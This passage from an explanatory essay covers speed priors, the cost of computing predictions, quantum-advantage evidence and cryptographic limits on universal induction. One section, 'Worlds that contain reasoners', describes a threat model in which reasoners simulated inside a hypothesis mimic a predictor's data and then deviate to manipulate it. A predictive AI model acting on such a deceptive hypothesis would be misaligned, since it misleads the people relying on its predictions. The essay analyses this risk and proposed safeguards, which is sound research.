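Suppose the source is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and D is 50 after a million tosses. The informed predictor always guesses heads and makes about 100,000 mistakes. Under the bound, the other predictor makes at most 100 + 2√5,000,000, or about 4,570, more mistakes, which is less than half a percent of the tosses. If the source were deterministic with the same D, L would be zero and the bound would be 100 mistakes. The real value of D depends on the source and could be much higher for a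 complicated one.

The proof works by turning the true source into a program that draws samples from it:

1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into sections, one for each possible string of n bits, and make each section as wide as the string's probability. A machine reads coin flips as the digits of a binary fraction and prints each output bit as soon as the flips have settled it.
2. A string with probability q corresponds to a section of width q. Every such section contains a binary interval at least a quarter as wide, so the string has a program of at most about log₂(1/q) + 2 bits on this machine.
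3. For each output bit, the machine calculates the probabilities of two continuations. Each calculation takes polynomial time, and so does the whole procedure.
4. S_Kt(x) is therefore at least the true probability of x divided by a polynomial in n, up to a constant factor. The logarithm of a polynomial grows like log n, which gives the bound on D.

A general theorem by Hutter then converts D into the bound on total loss. Unlike Vovk's method, this approach does not require choosing a polynomial in advance.

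### Random data and the double penalty for length

S_Fast has nearly the same guarantee for deterministic sequences. In the example with the 20-bit program and a million observations, its bound is 2 × 20 + 40, or about 80 mistakes, compared with 60 for S_Kt. The difference comes from counting the program's length twice, which adds only 20 to the bound however long the record gets.

On random data, the programs that print the record contain the random outcomes, which take about 0.47 bits per toss for the coin that lands heads 90% of the time. S_Fast counts these bits twice, so the bound on its log loss is about 0.94 bits per toss, only slightly below the one bit lost by always predicting 1/2. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the bound is 1.44 bits, so it doesn't guarantee that S_Fast does better than always predicting 1/2.

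Filan and colleagues prove only that S_Fast(x) is at least μ(x)² divided by a polynomial, where μ(x) is the true probability of the record x. Because μ(x) is squared, the bound on D includes the randomness of the data, which can grow in proportion to n.

On a typical random record, S_Fast(x) falls about as fast as μ(x)², so the square is not just a weakness of the proof. Let k be the length of the shortest program for x. Each term 2^−2l/t is at most 2^−l × 2^−k, and summing the terms shows that S_Fast(x) is at most a constant times M(x) × 2^−k. The factor 2^−k is never larger than M(x), and M(x) is not much larger than μ(x) on such a record, so the product is at most about μ(x)².

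The effect on individual predictions is less clear once the predictor has rescaled them to sum to 1. If the squares carried over exactly to the next toss of the 90% coin, heads and tails would have values in the ratio 0.81 to 0.01, which rescales to a 98.8% probability of heads. A predictor that only has to guess the more likely side would make no extra mistakes, but its overconfidence would raise its log loss from 0.47 to about 0.65 bits per toss. The polynomial factors could change the result for any particular toss, so this calculation only illustrates what might go wrong.

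In their published abstract, Filan and colleagues call the performance of S_Fast on random data an open question, and in the paper they say they suspect that S_Fast has no guarantee like the one for S_Kt. The question has attracted little attention. The Australian National University's page for the paper shows only six Scopus citations.

### Preferring fast programs is not the same as predicting fast

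Making a prediction requires the prior's values for both possible continuations of the record. Filan and colleagues calculate these values by running FAST and adding up the contributions of the programs it finds, until the programs not yet found can contribute only a small share of the total. They prove that the computing times in the table are enough to reach any fixed relative accuracy.

| Prior | Any record of n bits | Record from a polynomial-time sequence |
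|---|---|---|
| S_Fast | exponential: 2 to a multiple of n | polynomial |
| S_Kt | doubly exponential: 2 to an exponential function of n | exponential: 2 to a polynomial in n |

S_Kt has a better prediction guarantee than S_Fast but takes longer to compute, because of long programs that run quickly. After k phases of FAST, the missing programs can add at most 2^−k to S_Fast, as shown earlier. For S_Kt, there could be up to 2^(k+1) missing programs of k + 1 bits that each take only k + 1 steps. Each would have a weight of 2^−(k+1)/(k + 1), so together they could add 1/(k + 1). This remainder shrinks extremely slowly relative to the work, which doubles with each further phase.

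Suppose a 20-bit program prints the record in 1,000 steps, and the predictor wants the missing programs to make up less than 1% of the total. For S_Fast, 57 phases, or about 1.6 × 10^19 steps, are enough. For S_Kt, the method of Filan and colleagues needs up to 210 billion phases. These figures are upper limits, so a cleverer method might need far fewer phases.

The entry for S_Fast is polynomial, but the computing time can still be very large. If an l-bit program prints the record in f(n) steps, the calculation takes roughly 2^2l × f(n) steps, times a logarithmic factor. The factor 2^2l is about 10^12 for a 20-bit program and about 10^30 for a 50-bit program. The predictor also has to calculate the value of the continuation that breaks the pattern. One program for this continuation runs the original program for n bits and then prints the wrong bit. This program must include n, which takes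 about 2 log₂ n bits. Because S_Fast counts these bits twice, they multiply the computing time by a further n⁴, which is 10^12 for a record of 1,000 bits.

This procedure has one advantage over a fixed limit. The predictor needn't know beforehand whether the sequence is easy, because the calculation ends early when the data are simple.

The predictor takes a very long time on random data. For a sequence of 100 fair coin tosses, S_Fast is typically about 2^−200 or less, so the predictor must complete more than 200 phases to predict the next toss, which takes over 10^60 steps.

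Sampling with GUESS doesn't avoid the problem. Half of all runs have a time limit of only two steps, so a typical run is very short. But the average limit is infinite, because a limit of 2^i steps has probability 2^−i, so each value of i adds one step to the average. More importantly, we learn nothing about the record from most runs. The 20-bit program in the example comes up and finishes only about once in 2^50 (roughly 10^15) runs.

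A restricted version can work on small problems. According to *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber had earlier used a nearly identical search to find the connection strengths of an artificial neural network from a few training examples. He reports that on several toy problems the resulting network generalised to new cases better than traditional neural network methods could. The search used an assembler-like programming language and capped running times, which are the kinds of restriction a universal speed prior is meant to avoid.

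The diagonal argument described earlier rules out a close polynomial-time approximation of either prior. For accurate approximations, a small change to it gives a stronger result. Suppose that a program calculates S_Kt to within 1% and takes T(n) steps on a record of n bits. Build a sequence by always adding the bit to which the program gives the lower value. Then:

1. Each added bit leaves at most about 51% of the previous value of S_Kt, so after n bits the value is at most about 0.51^n.
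2. A program of some fixed length l can print the sequence by running the approximation at each step. Its running time is roughly n × T(n), give or take a polynomial slow-down.
3. S_Kt gives the sequence at least 2^−l divided by that running time. For this to be as small as 0.51^n, the running time has to grow exponentially, and so does T(n).

The same steps work for S_Fast, with 2^−2l in place of 2^−l. S_Fast therefore requires exponential time in the worst case, which matches Filan and colleagues' upper bound except for the exact rate of growth. For S_Kt, a gap remains between the exponential lower bound and the doubly exponential upper bound.

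By the same argument, speed priors take so much computation because they penalise a running time of t steps by only log₂ t bits. This small penalty guarantees good predictions on every sequence that some program can print in much less than 2^n steps, and no predictor can achieve that without exponential computation. A mixture that takes less computation must give up part of this guarantee, either by penalising running time far more heavily or by leaving programs out.

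*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* uses a version of S_Fast that includes only programs exactly as long as the n-bit record and stops after n² phases. The reported running time is about n⁴ × 2^n steps on an ordinary computer and n⁴ × 2^(n/2) on a quantum computer. For a 100-bit record, that is about 10^38 steps on the ordinary computer and 10^23 on the quantum one. Both figures assume that phase i runs each program for i steps, but FAST would run it for 2^(i−n) steps, which is far more in the late phases.

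The report conjectures that calculating this truncated prior is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If so, even a quantum computer is unlikely to do it in polynomial time. The truncated prior is also not guaranteed to be close to the full speed prior. Even closeness on average would not be enough, because *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a predictor that approximates a mixture well on average can have an extra error proportional to 1/w when the true hypothesis has weight w.

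## Which computation should count against a hypothesis

A speed prior lowers a program's weight for every step it takes to print the observations, but most hypotheses about the world describe far more than anyone observes. Newton's law of gravity, for example, covers every grain of dust in the solar system. A program that tracked all the dust would need an immense number of steps to print a table of eclipses, while an astronomer can get nearly the same table by tracking a few large bodies. We can therefore distinguish a hypothesis's simulation compute, which is needed to reproduce everything it describes, from its prediction compute, which is needed to get a usable prediction from it.

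The arguments for penalising slow hypotheses concern different computations. For a predictor with a deadline, only the computation needed to make predictions matters. Schmidhuber's argument is about a machine that generates the world, so it concerns the computation needed to simulate the world.

### Predicting three bodies

The amount of computation a prediction needs depends on the accuracy required. In the three-body problem, for example, the positions are real numbers with endless digits, so computing them means computing them to within a chosen error, as a commenter on *Efficient Induction* explains. A computer can do this by solving the problem in small time steps.

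The commenters disagree about how the work grows with the length of time predicted, t. The opening estimate is about t steps, but errors build up along the way. Computing time grows like t log t if extra digits are enough to control these errors, but it could grow like t² or worse if the time steps also have to shrink. With the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard way of taking such steps, using ten times as many steps over the same period makes the error about 10,000 times smaller. If errors merely add up, predicting ten times as far ahead with the same accuracy then takes about 18 times as many steps.

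Three bodies often move chaotically, so small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every year, it grows about a trillionfold over 40 years, and the Runge–Kutta method needs steps about 1,000 times shorter to compensate. Over 400 years, the steps would have to be 2^100 times shorter. Methods that become more accurate as the run gets longer can avoid this exponential increase in steps, but they still need about 400 extra binary digits for each starting position and velocity. Someone has to measure those digits, or the hypothesis has to include them, and each one adds one bit to its length. Numerical prediction therefore takes little computation over moderate times, and over long times ignorance of the starting state is usually a bigger obstacle than computing time.

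### Worlds made of circuits

*Efficient Induction* tries to make the prior account for how much computation a hypothesis needs. Its first construction describes a world by a starting state of N bits and a logical circuit, which is a network of simple gates such as AND and NOT. The circuit turns the N bits of the current state into K + N bits. The first K bits are the next observation, and the remaining N are the new state, which goes back into the circuit. The weight of a hypothesis falls exponentially with the length of this description.

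However, the description is at least as large as the world. If the world is a ring of a million cells, each 0 or 1, and each cell's new value depends on its two neighbours, then writing out the starting state takes a million bits. The circuit needs about a million gates, and naming the two inputs of each gate takes about 40 bits, so the whole description is about 41 million bits long. Overcoming such a low prior weight would take an enormous amount of data.

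But the same rule applies to every cell, so the improved construction replaces the state and the circuit with short programs that print them. One program could print the state as a single 1 followed by zeros, and the other could print the circuit by repeating the rule at every cell. A few hundred bits might be enough for both programs, including about 20 for the size of the ring.

A world of this kind has three costs:

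- the length of its description, in bits;
- the size of the universe, N;
- the complexity of the update rule, measured by the number of gates in the circuit.

The improved construction counts only the description. A world with 2^1000 cells would be almost as probable as one with a million cells, because 2^1000 is easy to write down.

A hard limit on computation would account for the other kinds of computation, but it would also limit the size of the universe a hypothesis can describe. If physics is local, so that each part of the world affects only its neighbours at each step, every cell needs a few gates. A limit of 10^12 gates per observation then excludes every universe of much more than 10^12 cells, however simple its laws and whatever the evidence. Limiting the gates relative to N instead is no better. *Efficient Induction* calls that approach doomed without giving a reason, but one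 problem is that a hypothesis could satisfy the limit by adding unused cells to its world.

The post's preferred penalty is the logarithm of the running time or of the circuit's size. Doubling the size of the universe then adds one bit, and a universe of 10^80 cells gets a penalty of about 266 bits. Halving the spacing of a three-dimensional grid adds three bits, or four if the time step also halves and the penalty is on running time. Enough evidence can outweigh such penalties. The penalty still discourages needlessly large universes, since one with 2^1000 cells gets a penalty of 1,000 bits.

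### Polynomial in what?

Under the extended Church–Turing thesis, the universe is computable in polynomial time. A commenter on *Efficient Induction* objects that this claim is meaningless, because "polynomial" describes how running time grows with the size of a problem, and there is only one universe.

The post's author sees problems with the obvious answers. If we measure running time against the size of the universe, padding the universe with junk makes the computation look faster. If we measure it against the number of observations, the measure fails for anyone who starts observing late, because the simulation has already run for billions of years before the first observation. The author also considers Turing machines a poor guide to the exponent. For example, a single-tape machine may take about n² steps on a task that takes a two-tape machine n steps, because its head has to move back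 and forth. Circuits avoid this problem.

The thesis makes more sense for a series of experiments, as the claim that an ordinary computer can imitate any physical device with at most a polynomial slow-down. We can build larger and larger versions of a device and compare their running times with those of the best ordinary program. Aaronson, in *More “tweets”*, suggests a box that factors large numbers efficiently. Such a box would refute the thesis for anyone who believes that no fast factoring program exists, and we could check its answers by multiplying the factors. Quantum mechanics predicts that someone could build this box, so the thesis is more likely to be true if it is stated in terms of quantum circuits instead of ordinary ones.

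### Does the cost of physics refute speed priors?

One commenter on *Efficient Induction* calls the speed prior "flat-out falsified by the observed extreme computational cost of physics". To test this claim, we can estimate how many operations the observable universe could have performed. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* cites a physical limit of about 10^51 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. The observable universe contains roughly 10^53 kilograms of ordinary matter and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so it could have performed at most about 10^121 or 10^122 operations. We can round this to 10^120 steps, because another factor of 100 would add less than seven bits to the penalty.

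S_Kt penalizes a hypothesis that needs 10^120 steps by log₂(10^120), or about 399 bits. The penalty for a hypothesis that needs only 10^20 steps is about 66 bits, which is 332 bits smaller. If the slower hypothesis predicts better by 0.01 bits per observation, it makes up this difference after about 33,000 observations. So the size and age of the universe alone don't refute the speed prior.

Quantum physics is a more serious problem. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing the joint state of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers. The standard way to simulate them on an ordinary computer is to store and update all of these numbers, which adds a penalty of about n bits under S_Kt. Simulating a universe of 10^80 particles this way would add a penalty on the order of 10^80 bits. All the data that people have ever stored come to far less than 10^30 bits, so no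 evidence could outweigh that penalty.

But the commenter's phrase "observed cost" confuses a theory with its data. People observe measurements, and a speed prior is a distribution over records of measurements. It gives most of its weight to programs that print the record with little computation, whether or not they simulate everything in our best theory. Our observations count against the prior only if no program can print them with little computation.

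### What a cheaper imitation would get wrong

Suppose a program imitates the world using classical approximations and simulates quantum states exactly only when they are small. If it predicts the same observations as quantum mechanics, a predictor loses nothing by using it. It differs from quantum mechanics only if it gets some observations wrong, most obviously those that depend on large entangled states, in which the qubits have no separate descriptions. The program would then predict that a quantum computer above a certain size gives wrong answers, however well engineers build it.

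That size could be surprisingly large. If an imitation already uses 10^120 steps on the rest of the world, simulating a million operations on 379 qubits would roughly double its computation, which adds only one bit to its penalty. An experiment with 100 qubits could be far beyond what any computer on Earth can simulate and still add almost nothing to the penalty for such a program. Current experiments therefore test only imitations that use far less computation.

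Even for those, the standard method gives only an upper limit on the computation needed. In one IBM experiment with 70 qubits, the experimenters estimated that an ordinary computer might need up to 10^25 seconds to produce the same number of samples. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, did it in 1,265 seconds on eight graphics processors, compared with 1,950 seconds on the quantum hardware. They found that half of the 70 output bits are fair coin flips, and that a state of 2^35 numbers is enough to generate the other half. For n qubits, this lowers the limit from about n bits to about n/2. The highest estimate of the running time was too high by a factor of roughly 2^70, or 70 bits.

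Such reversals are common. Hagar (2026), in *The NISQ Trap*, claims that within eighteen months, all but one of the flagship demonstrations on today's noisy quantum computers were either reproduced classically or found to have a classically tractable structure. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, nevertheless argues that quantum computers have already outperformed classical ones, although fewer than half of the researchers he informally asked agreed. His best evidence comes from experiments that sample the output of random circuits. As far as he knows, only the original 2019 experiment, which used 53 qubits, has been fully simulated classically, and later ones have used up to 98.

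Hangleiter's strongest argument assumes that nature isn't trying to fool the experimenter. He needs this assumption because the usual benchmark measures only whether a device tends to produce strings that the ideal circuit makes probable, and some fast programs can score well on it without doing the intended computation. Physicists have good reason to make the assumption, but it rules out the hypothesis that a speed prior favours, in which a faster program imitates the world by taking shortcuts of this kind.

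Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources*, avoid unproven assumptions about the best classical program. In their task, a device prepares a state from one random input and then measures it according to another. Their quantum computer used 12 qubits, and they prove that a classical device would need at least 62 bits of memory between the two stages to match its score. This counts against the idea that 12 qubits are really 12 ordinary bits. But the proof bounds memory, not running time, and a program imitating the world could easily store 62 bits. The proof also requires truly random inputs, which don't exist according to Schmidhuber's theory.

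Factoring is a less demanding test than it appears, because an imitation could use the best classical algorithm instead of simulating the qubits. For a 2,048-bit number, the usual estimate is around 2^112 operations, well below 2^399. A reliable computation on, say, 1,000 error-corrected qubits with no classical shortcut would refute the speed prior more clearly. The least penalized program that gets it right would have a penalty of about 1,000 bits for running time. If an imitation has a penalty of 399 bits for running time and 100 more for specifying where it breaks down, the prior gives odds of about 2^500 to 1 against the computation working. If the computation worked anyway, it would be hard to defend the prior as a description of how the world came about.

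### Schmidhuber's predictions

Schmidhuber accepts this implication. In 2003 he predicted that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well", assuming that the speed prior, or a similar prior for a less efficient computation, generated our universe.

One prediction is that the universe won't last many times longer than it already has. The probability that it will last 2^n times as long is at most 2^−n, so the probability of reaching 1,024 times its present age is below one in a thousand. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* notes that the bound could fail if the early history was unusually hard to compute. Nobody can check the prediction in any reasonable time.

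Another prediction is that apparent randomness comes from a short, fast program. If so, the moments at which separate neutrons decay may follow a common pattern, and so may measurements on distant entangled particles. Physicists know of no such pattern. In 2003 Schmidhuber explained this by saying that few people had looked. He also admits that searching for any fixed period without finding a pattern would not refute the prediction. Part of a simple sequence can look patternless if most of its terms are missing, and the program might even prevent observers inside the universe from discovering it.

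He also expects algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from the environment not to scale well. This is hard to test because a good enough pseudorandom source would serve most algorithms just as well.

The prediction about quantum computers is the easiest to test. Levin may share Schmidhuber's doubts about them. Aaronson's *Whether or not God plays dice, I do* quotes an online commenter who counts Levin among those who reject the idea that quantum computers can scale to useful sizes. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber allows that machines for simulating quantum systems may work, but not universal ones that break codes. This exception is hard to reconcile with his reasoning, because simulating quantum systems can also take exponential time on an ordinary computer.

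Schmidhuber's prediction could still prove right if error correction can't keep up as machines grow, but the evidence is moving against it. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* reports that Quantinuum estimates about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of checking on its 98-qubit machine, compared with 772 for an earlier Google chip. According to Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025), a Harvard-led team used 448 atoms to push errors below the threshold at which adding qubits reduces them further. Code-breaking is still some way off. Hangleiter estimates that it requires a few thousand error-corrected qubits and billions of operations, and he expects the next generation of machines to have about 100 such qubits and run up to a million operations.

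### Is slow physics less likely to be true?

Many people feel that the time it takes to simulate a law of physics has no bearing on whether the law is true. If someone proved that no ordinary computer can simulate quantum mechanics in polynomial time, few physicists would trust the theory less. The title of one online discussion, *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance*, states this view. A commenter there disagrees, arguing that if a program simulates two people and the second takes twice as much computation, the first should "in some sense exist twice as much".

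Schmidhuber gives a more developed argument in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. He imagines a "Great Programmer" with large but limited resources who computes all possible universes by the fastest method, FAST. An observer in one of these universes knows that the programmer has enough resources to compute at least one copy of the observer, but not how far the computation will go. Since larger computations are less likely, the observer should give less weight to histories that would be computed only in a very late phase.

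This would be a reason to penalise hypotheses that take more computation to simulate if we had grounds for believing in such a programmer. We have no independent evidence of one, and even a programmer with limited computing power might own a quantum computer. Quantum physics would then take little computation to simulate, and the prediction about quantum computers would disappear. For an ordinary speed prior, replacing the classical reference machine with a quantum one can change the penalty on a hypothesis by an exponential factor in running time, so the argument depends heavily on the choice of machine.

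The intuition that a physical theory can be true even if it is slow to compute therefore seems sound. A predictor can believe a theory without calculating with it, so it can accept this intuition and still penalize hypotheses for the computation their predictions require when deciding which ones to run.

### Worlds that contain reasoners

Some people also favour time penalties as a guard against manipulation. A short program can describe an entire universe, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. Because M ignores running time, the program keeps its weight however long it runs. If the beings realised that someone elsewhere was predicting with a simplicity prior, they could make their program's output match that person's data for a while, then depart from it when a false prediction would serve their purposes. A time penalty seems to help because running a whole universe takes much longer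 than predicting the data directly.

The objection to a logarithmic penalty is that it is too small and doesn't single out the harmful hypotheses. A hypothesis that simulates a universe for 10^120 steps loses 399 bits, but so does a harmless one that predicts the data by simulating our own universe from the beginning. A much heavier penalty would remove both. It might still leave fast programs that contain reasoners, since the simplest efficient way to predict complicated data may be to reason about what matters in the data.

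One proposal is to penalize the laws of the simulated world in such a hypothesis only for their length, and the rule that picks the observations out of that world for its computation. An honest hypothesis would then lose little weight for a long description of where the observer is, a penalty that might otherwise have given the beings an advantage. One objection is that a giant universe could run every possible program, so that the rule would only have to select the right one. Supporters reply that the rule would have to be large enough to identify that program, and that drawing a suitable rule at random would be less likely than drawing the program itself.

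## Why prediction can stay hard when every hypothesis is fast

The cut-offs and penalties discussed so far depend on how long a hypothesis takes to run. But a predictor also has to work out which hypothesis fits the data, and this can take vastly more computation than running the right one, a difference that modern cryptography relies on.

### Functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse

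A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Multiplication is therefore a candidate for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time program can compute it, but any polynomial-time program given only f(x) for a random input x has a negligible chance of finding x or another input with the same output. "Negligible" means that for every fixed k, the chance is below 1/nᵏ once the input length n is large enough.

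Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, list candidates based on factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices, and note that quantum computers could break many of the classic ones.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random seed into a longer string that no fast program can tell from coin flips. For any fast test that answers yes or no, the chance of a yes must be almost the same for the generator's output as for real coin flips. Such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. The construction is simplest when the one-way function f is a permutation, which means that it maps the strings of each length onto one another without repeats:

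1. Draw a random seed s and compute f(s). Because f is a permutation, f(s) is as random as s.
2. Choose some positions in s at random and record whether the number of 1s there is odd or even. The choice of positions can be public. Even so, no fast program can guess this extra bit from f(s) noticeably better than chance.
3. Repeat with f(s) in place of s to get another bit, and continue for as long as needed.

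A fast program can't predict the resulting bits either. If it guessed the next bit correctly noticeably more than half the time, counting its correct guesses would distinguish the bits from coin flips.

### A million bits from a 100-bit seed

Suppose a generator turns a 100-bit seed into a million bits in one second, and the predictor knows the generator but not the seed. The predictor then has 2^100 hypotheses, one for each seed, each with weight 2^−100.

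A predictor with unlimited computing power needs very little data. A wrong seed matches the first k bits with probability about 2^−k. After 100 bits, about one wrong seed remains on average, and after 120 bits the chance that any remains is about one in a million. The Bayesian mixture therefore loses roughly one bit on each of the first hundred observations and almost nothing afterwards. Its total loss on the million bits is at most 100 bits.

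The obvious way to find the seed is to try each one and compare its output with the record. A wrong seed's output usually differs from the record within a few bits, but there are about 1.3 × 10^30 seeds. At a trillion seeds per second, trying them all would take about 40 billion years. A predictor that skips this search and always answers 1/2 loses a million bits.

The right hypothesis is short and fast. If the generator's program has 1,000 bits and the seed has 100, the combined program has 1,100. If that program takes a billion steps to print the million bits, the speed prior S_Kt penalizes its running time by only 30 bits. A time limit strict enough to exclude this hypothesis would also exclude most other useful ones.

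For some generators, a predictor can find the seed much faster than by trying every one. Suppose each output bit only records whether a fixed selection of the seed's bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each observed bit then gives a linear equation in the seed's 100 unknown bits. After slightly more than 100 observed bits, the schoolbook method of elimination finds the seed in about a million steps, so this generator isn't pseudorandom. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the generators that cryptographers trust, or proved that none exists.

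### A second condition on usable hypotheses

The usability argument requires only that the predictor can run each hypothesis, and all 2^100 seeds meet that requirement. It should therefore also require that the predictor can either find the hypotheses that fit the data or compute their weighted average without finding them.

This condition applies to a set of hypotheses as a whole, whereas running time applies to each hypothesis separately. A predictor could include any particular seed, or any trillion of them. If it can try 2^40 seeds, it could keep that many and drop the rest. But it has no reason to keep one seed over another, so the probability that it keeps the right one is 2^−60.

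The earlier calculation for FAST counted the work of trying every program. Pseudorandomness implies that for some sets of fast hypotheses, no method does much better than that.

This result is stronger than Putnam's in one way. His construction gives each predictor its own bad sequence, and computing that sequence takes more computation than the predictor uses. A pseudorandom generator might take only n² steps to print n bits, yet its output on nearly all seeds would defeat predictors that take n^10 or n^100 steps. But Putnam's argument needs no unproven assumption.

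Vovk's polynomial-time predictor can cover a whole class of fast hypotheses because they are allowed to read so few program bits that the predictor can try every possible seed.

A hypothesis that doesn't include a particular seed can also be fast to sample from but slow to predict with. "Draw a seed at random, then print the generator's output" is a short program that runs quickly. As a probability rule, it gives almost certain predictions once about 120 bits have arrived, but nobody may be able to calculate them in time. The guarantee that Filan and colleagues prove for S_Kt on noisy data doesn't cover this case, because it requires a source whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate.

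### Hard for some records or for most

A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast program fails on some inputs, and hard on average if every fast program fails on a noticeable share of inputs drawn from a stated distribution. The difference shows in the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables and 1,000n conditions, each on three variables, has a setting of the variables that meets every condition. Almost no random formula of this kind has such a setting, so a program that always answers "no" is nearly always right. But in the worst case the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The program that always answers "no" is still occasionally wrong, and Liu and Pass note that it is an open question whether a fast program could decide most of the random formulas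 without ever being wrong, if it may decline to answer the rest.

A worst-case hardness result shows only that some records are hard to predict, and a predictor might never encounter them. The assumption that one-way functions exist concerns average-case hardness. It implies that a predictor would usually fail if the seed were random.

A natural problem to study is finding the shortest program that prints a record within a given number of steps. Anyone can check whether a proposed program does this in time by running it. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note that nobody knows whether deciding if such a program exists below a given length is NP-complete. It is also unknown whether a fast method for estimating the shortest length for every record would make all problems with easily checked solutions easy, even on average.

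### Extrapolating every fast program

Suppose that a known polynomial-time program uses coin flips to print a string, and we see only the beginning. Extrapolating the string means drawing a continuation with roughly the right conditional probabilities. Universal extrapolation is possible if a fast method can do this for every polynomial-time program. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin showed that universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

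One half of the proof is short. Given a one-way function f, a program can draw a random string r and print f(r) followed by r. Anyone who could extrapolate the program's output after seeing f(r) would find an input that gives f(r), so f would not be one-way.

The other half uses a result of Impagliazzo and Luby. If one-way functions don't exist, then for any fast function, a fast program can not only find an input that gives a particular output, but can draw one almost uniformly from all such inputs. To extrapolate a program:

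1. Treat the beginning of its output as a function of its coin flips.
2. Given the observed beginning, draw a random set of coin flips that would have produced it.
3. Run the program on those flips and read off the rest of the output.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states this precisely. For any polynomial p, the joint distribution of the recovered flips and the output must be within 1/p(n) of the true one. This must hold for every public input to the program, but only for infinitely many input lengths n. Because it only has to hold on average over the coin flips, the guarantee covers typical outputs and may fail on rare ones.

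In this setting the predictor knows which program produced the data and still can't predict it, so the number of programs to choose from isn't the only source of difficulty.

### Measuring how far a record can be compressed

Liu and Pass prove a second equivalence, which uses the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K^t. This is the length of the shortest program that prints the string within t(n) steps, where n is the string's length. For every polynomial t(n) that is at least (1 + ε)n for some constant ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial p, every polynomial-time program, even a randomized one, gets K^t wrong for at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

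Pseudorandom generators make K^t hard to compute in the worst case. The seed and the generator's program together give a short, fast description of the generator's output. A string of coin flips almost never has such a description, since fewer than one in 500,000 strings have a program at least 20 bits shorter than themselves. A program that computed K^t correctly for every string could therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin flips.

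This doesn't yet show that K^t is hard on average. With 100-bit seeds and million-bit outputs, the generator's outputs make up about 2^−999,900 of all million-bit strings, so a program could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about almost all strings. Liu and Pass solve this with a generator that lengthens its seed by only a logarithmic number of bits and preserves nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are then common enough that a program with few errors can't be wrong about all of them.

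The other direction uses a function that takes a length and a program of that length, runs the program for t steps, and returns the length along with the output. Anyone who could reverse this function could find K^t for a string by trying to reverse it for each length in turn, starting with the shortest. So if K^t is hard to compute on average, the function must be hard to reverse.

The average is over uniformly random strings, most of which can't be compressed, so a program that always answers n is usually close to the right value. The hard part is recognising the few strings that are slightly compressible. The theorem doesn't directly apply to the records a scientist is likely to see.

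*One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) compares K^t with polynomial-time dimension for infinite sequences. Polynomial-time dimension measures how well polynomial-time betting strategies can exploit the regularities in a sequence. Without time limits, the corresponding measures of compression and betting agree. If one-way functions exist, the polynomial-time measures don't agree, so a sequence can have short, fast descriptions that no fast betting strategy can exploit.

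### What would make universal induction fast

Hirahara and Nanashima asked which assumptions would let a fast program do Solomonoff-style induction. In the version that Goldberg and colleagues describe, a program of at most s bits generates a sequence within a time limit. A learner that doesn't know the program must come within ε of the correct distribution for the next observation, except in a fraction δ of cases. With unlimited computation, about s/(ε²δ) observations are enough. Hiroka, Hsieh and Shirakawa (2026), in *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States*, prove a matching lower bound in the relevant range, so computing power can't reduce the data needed much further.

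In 2023 Hirahara and Nanashima gave an average-case answer. If one-way functions don't exist, even ones that are secure at only infinitely many input lengths, a learner can predict how an observed record continues in time that grows exponentially with the record's computational depth. Depth is roughly how much longer the record's shortest fast description is than its shortest description of any kind. The output of a pseudorandom generator has almost no depth, because its shortest description is already fast. A record has great depth if a short program can print it only after a very long calculation.

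Fast random processes rarely produce deep data. If such a process chose the program that generates the data, the data's depth is usually at most logarithmic, and extrapolation takes polynomial time. But an opponent could choose a program whose output has a depth close to its own length, and extrapolation would then take exponential time.

In 2026 they removed this restriction by making a stronger, worst-case assumption. They assume that a fast randomised method exists that gives, for every string, an estimate between its unrestricted Kolmogorov complexity and its time-bounded complexity, up to a logarithmic error. A learner can then predict the output of every s-bit program in polynomial time. The learner lets its candidate programs read the older observations and requires them to reproduce only a short recent part of the record, which keeps the typical depth low.

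For one-bit observations, the bound on how many the learner needs is about s/(ε⁶δ⁵), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a 1,000-bit program (s = 1,000) with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, this is 10^14 observations, compared with a million when computation is unlimited. Goldberg and colleagues list closing this gap as an open problem. The assumption is also doubtful, because it implies that one-way functions don't exist.

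Another 2026 result by Hirahara and Nanashima is more useful if cryptography is secure. It needs no unproven assumption and applies to one source at a time. They prove that a fast program can predict a source to a fixed accuracy if and only if each block of the source's output can be computed quickly from a short description. The computation may also use the earlier blocks, which don't count toward the description's length.

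This condition separates pseudorandom sequences from ordinary patterns. Suppose we divide the million bits from the generator into blocks of 40. The whole record has a short description because the description states the seed only once. But a program that prints a single block has to either contain the 100-bit seed again, which is longer than the block, or recover it from the earlier blocks by a search that takes too long. If the sequence simply alternates, a tiny program can continue the pattern from the previous block. We can therefore state the second condition on usable hypotheses in terms of description length, as long as we measure the description length of each new block given the past.

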